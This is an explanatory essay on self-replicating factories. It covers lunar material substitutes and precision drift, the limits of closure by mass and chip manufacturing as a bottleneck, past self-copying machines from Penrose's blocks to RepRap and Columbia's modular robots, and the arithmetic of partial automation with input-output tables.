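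In *Lunar Demandite* (2022) and other papers, the engineer Alex Ellery worked out which materials a lunar factory could substitute. Silicone could replace rubber, and aluminium or nickel could replace copper in wiring. Both metals conduct less well than copper, nickel only about a quarter as well, so the wires would have to be thicker or run hotter. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery also expects 3D-printed motors to perform worse at first than ordinary ones, which have been refined for a century.

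Some elements can be left out with little loss. Much of the chromium in steel prevents rust, and iron doesn't rust on the airless Moon, so a lunar factory could omit that chromium, though a factory on Earth would still need it. Ellery thinks titanium parts can do without vanadium, since medical implants already do. But he describes the usual alloy, which contains vanadium, as significantly stronger than pure titanium, so parts made without it would probably be weaker.

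He leaves it to later studies to determine how natural impurities would affect the metals and what happens when alloys lack their usual minor ingredients. Both could matter a great deal. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* describes an early test of another lunar material that suggests how variable crude materials can be. Researchers melted imitation lunar soil with a laser and crushed ten small samples. Their strength averaged 94 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 56. When strength varies this much, a designer who cannot tell weak pieces from strong ones has to make them all thicker.

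Simple, sturdy parts also generally last longer and behave more predictably, according to the NASA team's *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*. And a factory that starts crude can improve. Metzger and colleagues assume that the third generation of machines would be only 1.5 times as heavy as the imported ones, and that the weight penalty would be gone from the fourth generation on, because each generation would make better materials for the next.

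### How crude tools make precise ones

A closed factory cannot buy a new precision tool when an old one wears out. It has to make one that is just as good, and so does every factory copied from it. If each generation only copies the dimensions of the last, errors build up. Suppose each copy of a gauge is off by 0.01 mm. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and after 100 generations the gauge is typically off by 0.1 mm. If every copy is 0.01 mm too short, the gauge is off by 1 mm.

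Casting can cause much larger errors because aluminium shrinks by roughly 1% as it cools. If a factory used its finished castings as patterns for the next factory's castings, parts would be almost 10% too small after ten generations. The NASA team's casting robot works from a library of sample parts. Those samples would have to be slightly oversized, and the factory would have to carve new ones from numerical dimensions for each new factory.

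Toolmakers avoid such drift by checking their work against something other than an older tool. To make a flat plate without having one to copy, they start with three rough plates. They coat one with dye, press it against another, and scrape away the high spots that the dye marks. Two plates can match if one is hollow and the other bulges, but with three plates, every pair can match only if all three are flat. Similarly, a toolmaker who divides a circle into equal parts can check the result because the parts must add up to one full turn.

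Factories can use laser light as a standard of length, and the NASA team notes that lasers can measure to within a micrometre. A gas laser's wavelength depends almost entirely on the gas, not on how accurately the factory built the laser, so the hundredth factory could check its gauges against the same length as the first.

The team also considered whether a laser could make its own mirrors, which some engineers saw as a major obstacle. An adviser argued that a laser is accurate enough to finish a rough mirror for another laser, but this is doubtful. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives the accuracy of laser cutting as about 0.01 mm per centimetre. That is roughly one wavelength of the carbon dioxide laser the team chose, and mirrors usually have to be accurate to a small fraction of a wavelength. Grinding and polishing would work better. Two discs rubbed together in varied directions with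 abrasive between them wear into matching spherical surfaces, so even crude equipment can make a good curved mirror.

Errors in the instructions are easier to control, because a computer can detect and repair damaged data. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes error-correcting codes to stop self-replicating machines on the Moon from evolving. The same codes would keep the drawings accurate from one generation to the next.

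Scraping, grinding and measuring take time, and people traditionally did the finest work by hand. The NASA team therefore advised against specifying more accuracy than a part needs. Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 mm on small parts but can be off by 2 mm across a metre, which is acceptable for a bracket but not for a bearing. A factory could also import its reference gauges, but *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* counts indispensable calibration equipment as outside support, however little it weighs.

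### Why closure by mass is flattering

Space engineers measure closure by mass because freight is so expensive. Metzger and colleagues used a launch price of about $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, and estimated that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires launching four. At that price, sending a 100-ton factory would cost $4 billion. If the factory can make 96% of its own mass, each copy needs only four tons from Earth, which would cost $160 million to send.

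The early estimates of 90–96% closure measured this saving, but they are a poor guide to how much of the difficult work the factory has taken over. Suppose, for illustration, that the 96 tons it makes are steel and similar materials worth $5 a kilogram, and the four tons it imports are electronics and precision parts worth $1,000 a kilogram. The factory then makes 96% of its mass but only 11% of its value. On Earth, where freight is cheap, the share of value is more informative. It is also a better guide to embodied labour, because the price of a part has to cover the wages of the people who made it and its inputs.

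The percentage also depends heavily on what the factory contains. Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines is mostly heavy equipment, and electronics account for about 5% of its mass. To make that 5% locally, they set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment, about ten times the mass of the first set, for building dust-free laboratories. In Ellery's list for a typical spacecraft, electronics, sensors and the magnetic materials for motors come to 22%, so a factory that imported them would be only 78% closed. Some earlier lunar processing designs could extract only about half a dozen elements, and the NASA team did not expect them to exceed 60–90% closure of materials.

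A designer could raise closure by mass without making the factory any more independent. The NASA factory stands on a floor of melted lunar soil, and a thicker floor would increase the share of the factory's mass that it makes itself.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a probe could in theory copy all of its systems, but that the equipment for making every component would itself be too difficult to make. The proposed probe would therefore copy only part of itself and use general electronics and solar cells brought from Earth.

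Closure by value has a weakness too, because a cheap seal can be as indispensable as an expensive chip. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* recommends reporting which essential products a system can make, what outside help it uses, and how long it could run without deliveries. A factory with a large stock of imported seals could run longer, but it would still stop when the seals ran out.

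## Could such a factory make its own computer chips?

The NASA team, Lackner and Wendt, and the Autofac's designer all left unsolved how to make computer chips. Chips are the hardest import to replace because making them requires some of the world's most complicated machines, whose parts come from thousands of specialised companies. A self-replicating factory could import its chips, make cruder ones or keep its computers somewhere else, but it would then be less capable or still depend on outside industry.

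### What a chip plant needs

Most chips begin as quartz. A furnace turns it into silicon that is about 99% pure, which is still far too impure for electronics. Chemical plants convert this silicon into a volatile liquid, distil the liquid, and turn it back into solid silicon with less than about one impurity atom in a billion. Other companies melt the purified silicon, pull it into a single large crystal, and saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers.

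The chip plant, or fab, then builds circuits on the wafers layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and project a pattern onto it. They wash away part of the coating and etch the film underneath with reactive gases. The gases and chemicals must also be extremely pure, and each has its own suppliers.

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States describes the scale of such plants in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Its hundreds or thousands of specialised machines perform thousands of steps on each wafer, which can take months. Each cubic foot of air must contain no more than 10 or 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger.

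The most difficult machine is the one that projects the pattern. For the most advanced chips, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes such machines. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the latest models fire a laser at tiny droplets of tin 60,000 times a second, and the exploding tin gives off the light. Almost all materials absorb EUV light, so the machine must use mirrors instead of lenses. A single reflecting layer would return only about 1% of the light. According to Winston, the German company Zeiss therefore builds each mirror from up to 100 layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick.

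TrendForce puts the whole machine at roughly 100,000 parts, more than 35,000 of them in the optics. The NASA team assumed a million parts for its entire lunar factory, so one lithography machine would add about 10% to that count. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. A factory that built this machine would also need to build its lasers and vacuum pumps, the equipment that coats its mirrors, and the machines that make all of these. Many of these machines contain chips themselves.

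Some of the materials are scarce too. ASML's *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* gives the example of rare earth metals for magnets, which come from only a few places in the world. ASML's engineers found a second mixture of metals that works equally well, but a factory would still have to obtain the metals in that mixture.

### The NASA team's seven tons

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives the larger of the NASA team's two figures for the mass of its chip plant, 7 tons, and a power requirement of perhaps 20 kilowatts. Both numbers come from a 1980 personal communication, and the appendix doesn't break them down. Its argument that four simple processes could make every category of part applies only to bulk parts, not electronics.

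The seven tons the NASA team allowed for all its electronics equipment is far too little for a modern chip plant. ASML's newest lithography machine alone weighs 150 tonnes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*, which is about 21 times that allowance and one and a half times the mass of the whole seed.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the team was planning for the chips of its own time. A typical processor of the late 1970s had about 30,000 transistors, while a current AI chip has more than 100 billion. Much smaller machines could print the older circuits, and one lunar factory would need far fewer chips than a commercial fab sells. Perhaps a small production line for 1980 chips could fit within seven tons, though that would have to include furnaces, vacuum equipment and a clean room.

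Memory made from such chips would have been too heavy for the design. The most advanced memory chips of 1980 held about 65,000 bits, so storing the factory's 272-billion-bit description would have taken about four million of them. At a gram each, they would have weighed four tons, nearly twice the team's allowance for the entire computer. The factory would have needed either chips that held much more data or tape or disc storage, which would have added to the machines it had to copy.

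### Ways to avoid a modern chip plant

The easiest solution is to import chips as vitamins, but the chip industry's growth would eventually limit the factory's. The Samsung engineer cites a projection that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14% a year. Suppose a population of factories starts out buying a thousandth of all leading-edge chips and doubles every year. After a little over twelve years it would need all of them, and it could then grow by only 14% a year unless each factory used fewer chips. A stockpile would only postpone this limit.

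A factory could also make older kinds of chip. Motors, sensors and power supplies don't need the most advanced ones, and ASML reports that its customers still use almost every lithography system it has ever shipped. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC even made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV, using an earlier kind of ultraviolet light. But the machines that use this light are also very complicated, and the fab still needs pure chemicals and clean air. Making chips like those of the 1980s would require much simpler equipment, but the factory would need far more chips and electricity for the same computing.

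If a factory needs only a few chips, it can draw the circuits directly with an electron beam, which avoids the elaborate mirrors. But the beam draws one small area at a time, so it is much too slow to make chips in bulk.

Ellery proposes that lunar machines use vacuum tubes instead of any solid-state chips, because a factory could make the tubes from glass, nickel, tungsten and an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. He would arrange them into analogue neural networks, which calculate directly with electrical signals. His group used a circuit of two artificial neurons to steer a small rover around obstacles. The proposal depends on 3D-printing electronics, and as of 2017 the group had not yet printed any.

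Running a factory is much harder than steering a rover, which two neurons can do. A small modern language model has billions of adjustable weights, and an analogue version would need at least one component, such as a resistor, for each. Even at a tenth of a gram apiece, a billion resistors would weigh 100 tons, as much as the NASA team's whole seed. Ellery suggests fixing the weights in the hardware once the network is trained. This simplifies the circuit, but a factory facing a new problem would have to rebuild its controller instead of loading new software.

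The remaining option is to keep the main computers elsewhere, as the Autofac's designer does with his distant data centre. The factory then lacks information closure and stops, or at least becomes much less capable, when the connection fails. A factory on the Moon would also have to wait about 2.6 seconds for a reply from Earth, so it would need some local control for fast movements. It would still need chips for its radios, sensors and motors. The data centre would need new chips too, both to replace old ones and to control each new factory, so the system would still depend on a supply of chips, though most of them would go to the data centre.

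### Would chips limit growth?

The alternative is for automated industry to make modern chips itself, on the scale of the whole economy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine raw materials and build and run chip factories. The chips are used for better AI systems, which design better robots. How fast this cycle could run depends on how fast chip production can expand.

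In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (djbinder), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year with current technology. In 2026, readers commenting on the first post in his series disputed whether chip production would limit that growth. One had thought that leading-edge chips would plausibly be the main obstacle, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. That reader still expected rapid growth overall, and suggested that chips might become the limit only after about four doublings. Another wondered whether production of older kinds of chip might be much easier to scale up.

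Binder replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital needed, and that an industry can compensate for long lead times by building more at once. He was asking how fast an economy could grow once it was organized for growth, not how fast today's chip industry could expand. He also assumed that AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. On his figures, a server and its share of a data centre cost $425,000 and could do the thinking of about 130 workers, or about $3,300 per worker. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing power, the cost would be $3.3 million per worker, which Binder accepted could slow growth a great deal.

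The arithmetic supports him on lead times. If a fab takes three years to build and capacity has to double every year, seven fabs must be under construction for every one in operation. If builders spend evenly over those three years, the unfinished fabs tie up about 2.4 times as much capital as the working ones. An economy could afford that if fabs were only a few percent of its capital.

But money may not be what limits the chip industry. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML made a profit of €5 billion in three months and had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. Both increases together would multiply capacity by about 1.7, while doubling every year would multiply it by four. *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the company doesn't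 expect its planned supply to fully meet demand in either year. Still, ASML depends on skilled workers and would lose money if it expanded and demand then fell. Neither constraint would necessarily hold back an automated industry.

The Samsung engineer is more pessimistic than Binder's reader. He guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, together with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of leading-edge capacity only from 14% to about 17 or 18% a year. Capacity would double in a little over four years instead of five. He argues that concrete would still have to harden, ASML's suppliers would still have to expand, and engineers would still have to test processes on real wafers. However, his estimate covers only the next two to three years. A fab takes two to four years to build, so few fabs started by such an AI would open within that period.

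None of this settles the dispute. Binder's reader didn't estimate how fast chip production could grow. Binder said he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that a larger sector of his model might hide a chip shortage. His second post divides the economy into only 71 sectors, too few to reveal a shortage of something as specific as lithography mirrors. For a better answer, someone would have to trace the suppliers behind a fab and estimate how quickly each could copy its own equipment.

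### What the staff know

People do little of the routine work in a modern fab. According to the Samsung engineer, leading-edge fabs are fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair. Outside the production line, engineers still plan production, adjust the process and find out why chips fail, and people build the fab and install its machines. TechPowerUp reports that one of ASML's newest machines took 250 engineers six months to install. ASML also has about 10,000 people in customer support, including service engineers who keep its machines running.

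Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and don't write down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss whether AI could replace these people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

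Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it would be profitable. Lee isn't sure how profitable, because if the fabs didn't run much faster without people, their owners would save only the wages. Cotra answers that the main benefit would be more fabs, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the shortage is of expertise that is hard to write down. If so, companies have a strong reason to train AI on that expertise, but the training data is also harder to collect.

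Training times for technicians suggest that the physical tasks are easier to learn. The Samsung engineer says training takes eight to ten weeks for entry-level jobs and two years for a full qualification. But these trainees then work in running fabs alongside experienced staff, and Lee's scenario has no such staff.

Cotra also replies that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the work from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first. But experiments in a fab are slow. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when the fab produces many wafers. The Samsung engineer reports that leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of such trials to get a new process working well. If each trial takes three months, ten successive trials take two and a half years, however quickly the AI analyses the results. An AI could shorten this by running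 many trials at once and testing short sequences of steps separately.

Decades therefore seems too long for a single fab with working machines and a supply of spare parts. Lee doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and says he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. His argument is stronger when it includes the suppliers, because the fab would soon need new parts and chemicals from companies that had lost their staff too.

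The suppliers are also a problem for Cotra's argument about profit. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, points out that companies have less incentive to train AI on the many components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of that work, as language models learned many kinds of writing from broad training. That might work for similar tasks, but a small company that makes one seal or one chemical for a few customers may depend on details that no other company knows. A closed factory would have to learn those details too.

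## How far have machines that copy themselves got?

No machine has yet copied itself from raw materials. A few robots have assembled working copies of themselves, but only from parts that people had made. A 3D printer called RepRap makes about half of its own parts, but people have to assemble them. A self-replicating factory would have to both make its parts and assemble them, abilities that *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) calls self-manufacturing and self-assembly.

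### Blocks and toy trains

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger built the first known self-copying device in 1957. They wanted to start from very simple pieces, so they avoided prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells, as Lionel Penrose explains in *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (Scientific American, 1959). They cut blocks in two shapes, A and B, from plywood or hard rubber and set them on a track where the blocks could slide but not pass one another.

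When somebody shakes the track, loose blocks collide but don't join. If the track already holds one hooked pair, the pair tilts the loose blocks that bump into it, and those blocks hook together too. According to *From Idea to Reality*, an AB pair produces only AB pairs and a BA pair only BA pairs. The copies must also make copies, because the original pair can touch only its immediate neighbours and pairs farther along the track have to form against earlier copies.

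People cut the blocks and supply the energy by shaking, and the pair contributes only its shape. Penrose later designed a more elaborate machine made of two linked columns, each a stack of five blocks with hooks and levers. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the machine picks up two loose columns and splits down the middle into two machines, each with one old column and one new one.

Homer Jacobson of Brooklyn College began by imagining a machine that would search a junkyard for parts and assemble them. He found it hard to design a motor that could pick up another motor and put it down accurately, so he let the parts move themselves. In 1958 he adapted a model railway so that two kinds of self-propelled car, called heads and tails, ran around a loop with several sidings.

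A person started the copying by parking a head car and a tail car on one siding. When a loose head came past, the parked pair switched the points to send it onto the next siding, then did the same with a loose tail. The new pair took over the copying and the old one shut down. Each siding held one generation, and copying continued until the cars or the sidings ran out.

Much of the process depended on the track, which spaced the cars and stopped them in the right place. Each head car also carried its instructions from the start. Jacobson designed a train that would punch a copy of its instructions into a blank card, much as von Neumann's machine copies its tape, but Freitas and Merkle report that he apparently never built it.

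### Robots that assemble robots

In 2003 Jackrit Suthakorn, Andrew Cushing and Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University demonstrated a wheeled robot that could assemble a copy of itself without help. It worked from four prebuilt units: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. People placed the units at known positions on a two-by-three-metre floor and painted lines between them. The robot followed the lines, fetched the treads and the gripper one at a time, and pushed them onto the controller, where magnets and shaped blocks helped them lock together.

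Each copy took 135 seconds to build and started moving by itself 20 seconds later. Freitas and Merkle quote Suthakorn's report that all the copies could repeat the process. The team ran more than 20 trials, and in a few the robot made slight grasping errors because somebody had placed a unit badly.

The robot built a copy that could build another, which was the main test in Phase A of the NASA team's programme. But it made only three connections per copy, not many more than the imaginary robot that only inserts a fuse. *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* (Suthakorn and Chirikjian, 2006) points out that the copy's program was also already installed.

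Their students therefore tried to copy the controller from simpler electronic components. One machine followed von Neumann's plan. It read black and white marks as instructions and assembled both a new circuit and a new set of marks. Two others used no instructions. In these, a reading head moved along the original circuit, recognised each component by its colour code, and released a matching one from a feeder. After watching students try to build such machines, Suthakorn and Chirikjian judged that copying without instructions was simpler and more reliable.

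Copying by inspection needs no description of the machine, but all the machine's parts must be visible. It worked on a row of colour-coded components, and would be much harder with the inside of a motor. The students' rigs also copied only the circuit, not the prebuilt arms, feeders and reading heads around it.

Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, describe a robot made of identical cubes, which they built with Hod Lipson at Cornell University. Each cube is about the size of a fist and contains a motor, a microprocessor, electromagnets and the complete program for copying. Its two halves swivel against each other, so a stack of cubes can bend like an arm. According to Innovations Report's *Simple but seminal*, copying goes as follows:

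1. A stack of four cubes bends over and sets its top cube on the table.
2. The remaining three cubes pick up new cubes from feeding stations and add them to the one on the table.
3. The unfinished copy bends to help, because a stack can't reach over another stack of its own height.

Copying took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. Researchers kept the feeding stations filled, and plates in the floor supplied power. Two years later, *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007) still described copying over several generations as something the team hoped to achieve.

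Chirikjian told Weiss, a reporter for *Science News*, that the robot put complex parts together in a trivial way, and that starting with simple parts and ending with something complex would be more impressive. He was right about the cubes, but the same objection applies to his own 2003 robot, whose controller was probably more complicated than everything the robot did with it.

### Simpler parts

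Robots that start from simpler parts have to do more of the work of building their copies. *Robotic self-replication* (2007), by Chirikjian and Kiju Lee, describes a robot that assembles its copy from six units, each simpler than those used in 2003, in surroundings only partly arranged for it.

Matthew Moses, who later worked with Chirikjian, went further by building a machine from only 16 types of snap-together part, with an arm that moves along straight rails. It could assemble a copy of itself from parts that people supplied, but Jones and colleagues report that it needed outside help to finish because its structure wasn't stiff enough. Small, simple parts have many joints between them, and every loose joint makes the arm less accurate. Lano (2024) describes a similar design, a group of six small machines that each do one job and consist of five types of block.

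Much earlier, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had wanted to use standardised parts to build a workshop that could make all of its own machines. He began with an automatic assembly machine. *More Recent Developments* reports that he gave up in 1974, apparently without ever getting it to work.

Most recent projects have gone back to using sophisticated modules. In 2022 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described swarms of robots made of the same kind of block they carry and assemble, so that they could build more robots, or larger ones. In 2025 Lipson's laboratory, by then at Columbia University, published experiments on "robot metabolism", in which bar-shaped modules with magnetic ends joined into robots that grew by adding more modules but did not copy themselves. In both projects, people had to make the modules.

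The same Columbia laboratory demonstrated copying in October 2026. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one type of module, which has two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make one called a seal. A person watches the robot and steers it towards loose modules with three commands: step forward, turn left and turn right. The magnets attach each module on contact. When the robot has collected enough, the new modules fold into the shape of a second robot, and a programmed series of movements pulls the two apart.

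The team reports one successful run with each shape. The copies could move, but nobody had yet tested whether they could make further copies. The 2003 robot was more advanced in that it needed no driver and its copies could copy themselves. The Columbia robot's advantage is that its modules can lie scattered on the floor, though the driver has to find them.

### A printer that makes half of itself

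RepRap, by contrast, was designed by Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, to make parts and leave the assembly to people. He compared this to flowers, which need bees to reproduce and give them nectar in return. RepRap would reward its owners by printing useful things for them. He thought the arrangement suited both people and machines, because machines make accurate parts tirelessly but struggle with manual tasks that a small child can do.

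The printer melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers. Bowyer's team preferred this to cutting metal because it needs very little force. A machine tool needs a massive cast base to resist vibration, and a small machine would struggle to copy that. The team also rejected any printing method that needed a laser or an inkjet head, since the printer probably couldn't make one. Anything it couldn't make had to be cheap and easy to buy.

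In 2008 a team member in New Zealand, Vik Olliver, printed a set of parts and assembled them into a second printer. The copy then printed one of its own parts, so the experiment showed one full generation and the start of another. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) reports that the printer could make 48% of a copy's parts by number, excluding fasteners.

Sells expected that a redesign could raise the share to 67%. Three more print heads, for resin, a conductive alloy and a flexible plastic, might raise it to 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics. RepRap's website later gave the share as 70% and announced plans to print circuits, but not chips. These percentages count parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. They also don't account for making the plastic, which comes from a chemical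 industry that no RepRap can copy.

RepRap nevertheless spread quickly. Jones and colleagues estimate that people had built about 4,500 machines within two and a half years. To reach that number from a single printer, the population would have had to double about every two and a half months, but not all of the machines were made from parts printed by earlier ones. A writer for Hackaday, a hobbyist website, recalls that his group built one of the first in the United States from pieces of cut acrylic.

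RepRap could grow like this only because people did the assembly and its demand for motors and chips was tiny compared with world production. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), hardly any owners were printing other printers by then, because factories sold similar machines for much less. This supports the critic of the Autofac who doubted that a simplified, self-copying machine could beat ordinary industry. It is weaker evidence against a fully automated factory, which would have no assembly work to pay for.

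### How much does the machine do for itself?

"Self-replicating" can describe a pair of wooden blocks or a factory that starts from ore. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, compares such systems by their degree of self-replication:

degree = complexity of the whole machine / complexity of the parts it receives.

If the parts differ, he uses the most complicated one. Complexity can mean the number of pieces in an object, the number of steps or the energy needed to make it, or the length of the program that would produce it.

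The Cornell robot consists of four identical cubes, so if we add up their complexity, its degree is 4, however complicated each cube is. RepRap's degree depends much more on what we count. Suppose, for illustration, that a printer has 500 pieces, including those inside its motors, and that its most complicated purchased part is a motor with 20 pieces. Its degree is then 500 / 20 = 25. If we also count the transistors in its control chip, and there are 500,000 of them, the chip becomes the most complicated part and the degree falls to 500,500 / 500,000, or about 1.001.

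RepRap therefore scores much higher than the cubes on one count and lower on the other. It turns plain plastic into many different parts, which the cubes cannot do, but almost all of its complexity in the second sense comes ready-made in one chip.

Chirikjian suggests that the degree for artificial replicators so far might be in the tens or hundreds, compared with perhaps millions for a bacterium that builds itself from small molecules. Tens or hundreds seems high for robots made of three to five modules. The NASA team's lunar factory would score about a million if it really made a million parts from soil and we counted the soil as one simple part.

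The ratio doesn't show how hard the parts are to make. A pair of Penrose's blocks has a degree of only 2, half that of the Cornell robot, but anyone with a saw can make the blocks, while the robot's cubes need a chip industry. The ratio also leaves out help from the surroundings, so RepRap gets the same score whether a person or a robot assembles it.

Chirikjian measures one kind of help, the orderly arrangement of parts, with entropy:

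H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that a part lies in position i. If a part could lie in any of 1,000 equally likely positions, H is about 10 bits, and five such parts have about 50 bits between them. If every part always lies in the same marked spot, H is zero. The robot of 2003 faced almost no disorder because people had removed it beforehand. The Columbia robot faces much more, but its driver deals with it.

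Symmetry makes the disorder easier to handle. Either end of a Columbia module can attach to any end of another, so the robot has fewer ways to attach it wrongly. A factory could make its own standard parts symmetric too, but ore and scrap don't come in standard shapes.

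## How does partial automation multiply what each worker can produce?

Even if a factory still needs people, each worker can produce far more when machines do most of the work than when people do all of it.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work and machines take over 90 of them. In the time that workers once needed for one unit, they can now make ten. In general, if a is the automation share, each unit needs only (1 − a) of the old hours, so the same workforce can make

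1 / (1 − a)

times as much.

| Automation share | Hours left out of 100 | Output of the same workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation saves only nine more hours, a tenth of what the first 90% saved, but it multiplies output by ten again because it cuts the remaining work from ten hours to one. Small forecasting errors therefore matter a great deal near full automation. If a forecaster expects 99% and the true figure is 98%, output per worker rises to 50 times its original level instead of 100. Residual labour is often easier to reason about, because halving it always doubles what the workers can make.

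Using the same arithmetic, Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

In computing, the formula is known as Amdahl's law. It describes how the part of a program that has to run step by step limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people share with AI. However, Amdahl's law is about finishing one job sooner, and a factory can increase its output without finishing any unit sooner. If a machine takes 90 hours to do work that took a person 90 hours, the first unit is ready no earlier, but the workers can produce more because they can have ten units in progress at once.

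### What the formula takes for granted

How much output rises depends on how many of the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. Imagine a firm with 100 workers, ten of whom do the tasks that machines can't. If the other 90 can all switch to those tasks, output rises tenfold. If only 30 can, 40 people do the remaining work and output rises fourfold. If none can, output stays the same and the firm employs 90 fewer people. More machine work cannot make up the difference, because the remaining tasks are weak links, which the economists Jones and Tonetti model as complementary tasks.

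Ten times the output also takes roughly ten times the materials, and usually many more machines. Many steel mills and chemical plants already run day and night, so extra workers would add little without new equipment. Binder modelled an investment boom that begins once AI can do people's cognitive work. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in two more. If each product needs as much electricity as before, after six years there would be enough power to make only four times as much, even if the workforce could make ten times as much.

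People also have to want the extra output. If customers want only three times as much of a product, a firm that has automated 90% of the work needs 30 of its 100 workers, and the other 70 have to find something else to make. This happened in farming, where people ate only a little more as food became cheaper, and most farm workers moved into other jobs. Demand for goods in general can grow more. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output.

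Finally, automation must not create new human work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese internet company Alibaba in which 302 customer service workers supervised chats that an AI system handled, while still answering the remaining chats themselves. Anyone who counted the AI's chats as free of labour would overstate the saving. If the new work comes to a fraction n of the old hours, the gain is

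1 / (1 − a + n).

The new work that automation creates, such as supervision and repair, reduces the gain in output per worker most when automation is nearly complete. Suppose this work adds five hours for every 100 hours of the old work. At 90% automation, the gain falls from 10 times to 6.7 times. At 99%, it falls from 100 times to 16.7 times. Even if machines took over all the old tasks, the gain would be only 20 times.

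### One factory and its suppliers

A factory's own payroll shows only part of the work behind its products. Suppose a product takes 10 hours in the final plant and 90 hours upstream, in the mines, mills, power stations and parts factories that supply it. The plant's owner automates 99% of the work there, so 0.1 hours remain. Each worker in the plant can now turn out 100 times as much. But the product still takes 90.1 hours in all, so the gain for everyone involved is

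100 / 90.1 ≈ 1.11.

If the plant made 100 times as much, its suppliers would need about 100 times as many workers. Even if the plant had no staff, the overall gain could not exceed 1.12. Cutting upstream hours by 11% would help as much as automating 99% of the plant. Likewise, the Japanese metalworking factory with a crew of 10 would have multiplied output per worker by 75 within the plant, but not in the steelworks that supplied it.

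To find the total, we need to count embodied labour. This is harder than adding up hours along a chain because industries supply one another. For example, steelmakers use machines that are made with steel. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, account for this by recording what each industry buys from every other. The most recent detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, according to Binder.

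Here is an economy with only two industries:

- A ton of steel takes 5 hours of work in the steel mill and wears out a tenth of a machine.
- A machine takes 20 hours of work in the machine plant and 2 tons of steel.

Making one machine takes 20 hours in the plant and 10 hours in the mill for its two tons of steel, or 30 in total. But making that steel wears out a fifth of a machine, and replacing that takes a fifth of 30 hours, or 6. Making the steel for the replacement wears out more machinery, which adds 1.2 hours, and so on. The total, 30 + 6 + 1.2 + …, is 37.5 hours.

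We can get the same answer without the series. If m is the labour embodied in a machine and s is the labour embodied in a ton of steel, then

m = 20 + 2s
s = 5 + 0.1m,

which gives m = 37.5 hours and s = 8.75 hours.

Suppose the machine builders automate 99% of their work, cutting the 20 hours to 0.2. A machine then embodies 12.75 hours, and the gain is 2.9 times, not 100. If the steelmakers also automate 99% of their work, a machine embodies 0.375 hours and the gain is exactly 100. The simple formula therefore works for a whole economy if a is the share of all embodied hours that has been automated.

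With hundreds of industries, economists solve the same equations in matrix form:

λ = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹.

Here ℓ lists the hours each industry uses directly per unit of output, A is the table of what each industry needs from the others per unit, I is the identity matrix, and λ lists the embodied hours.

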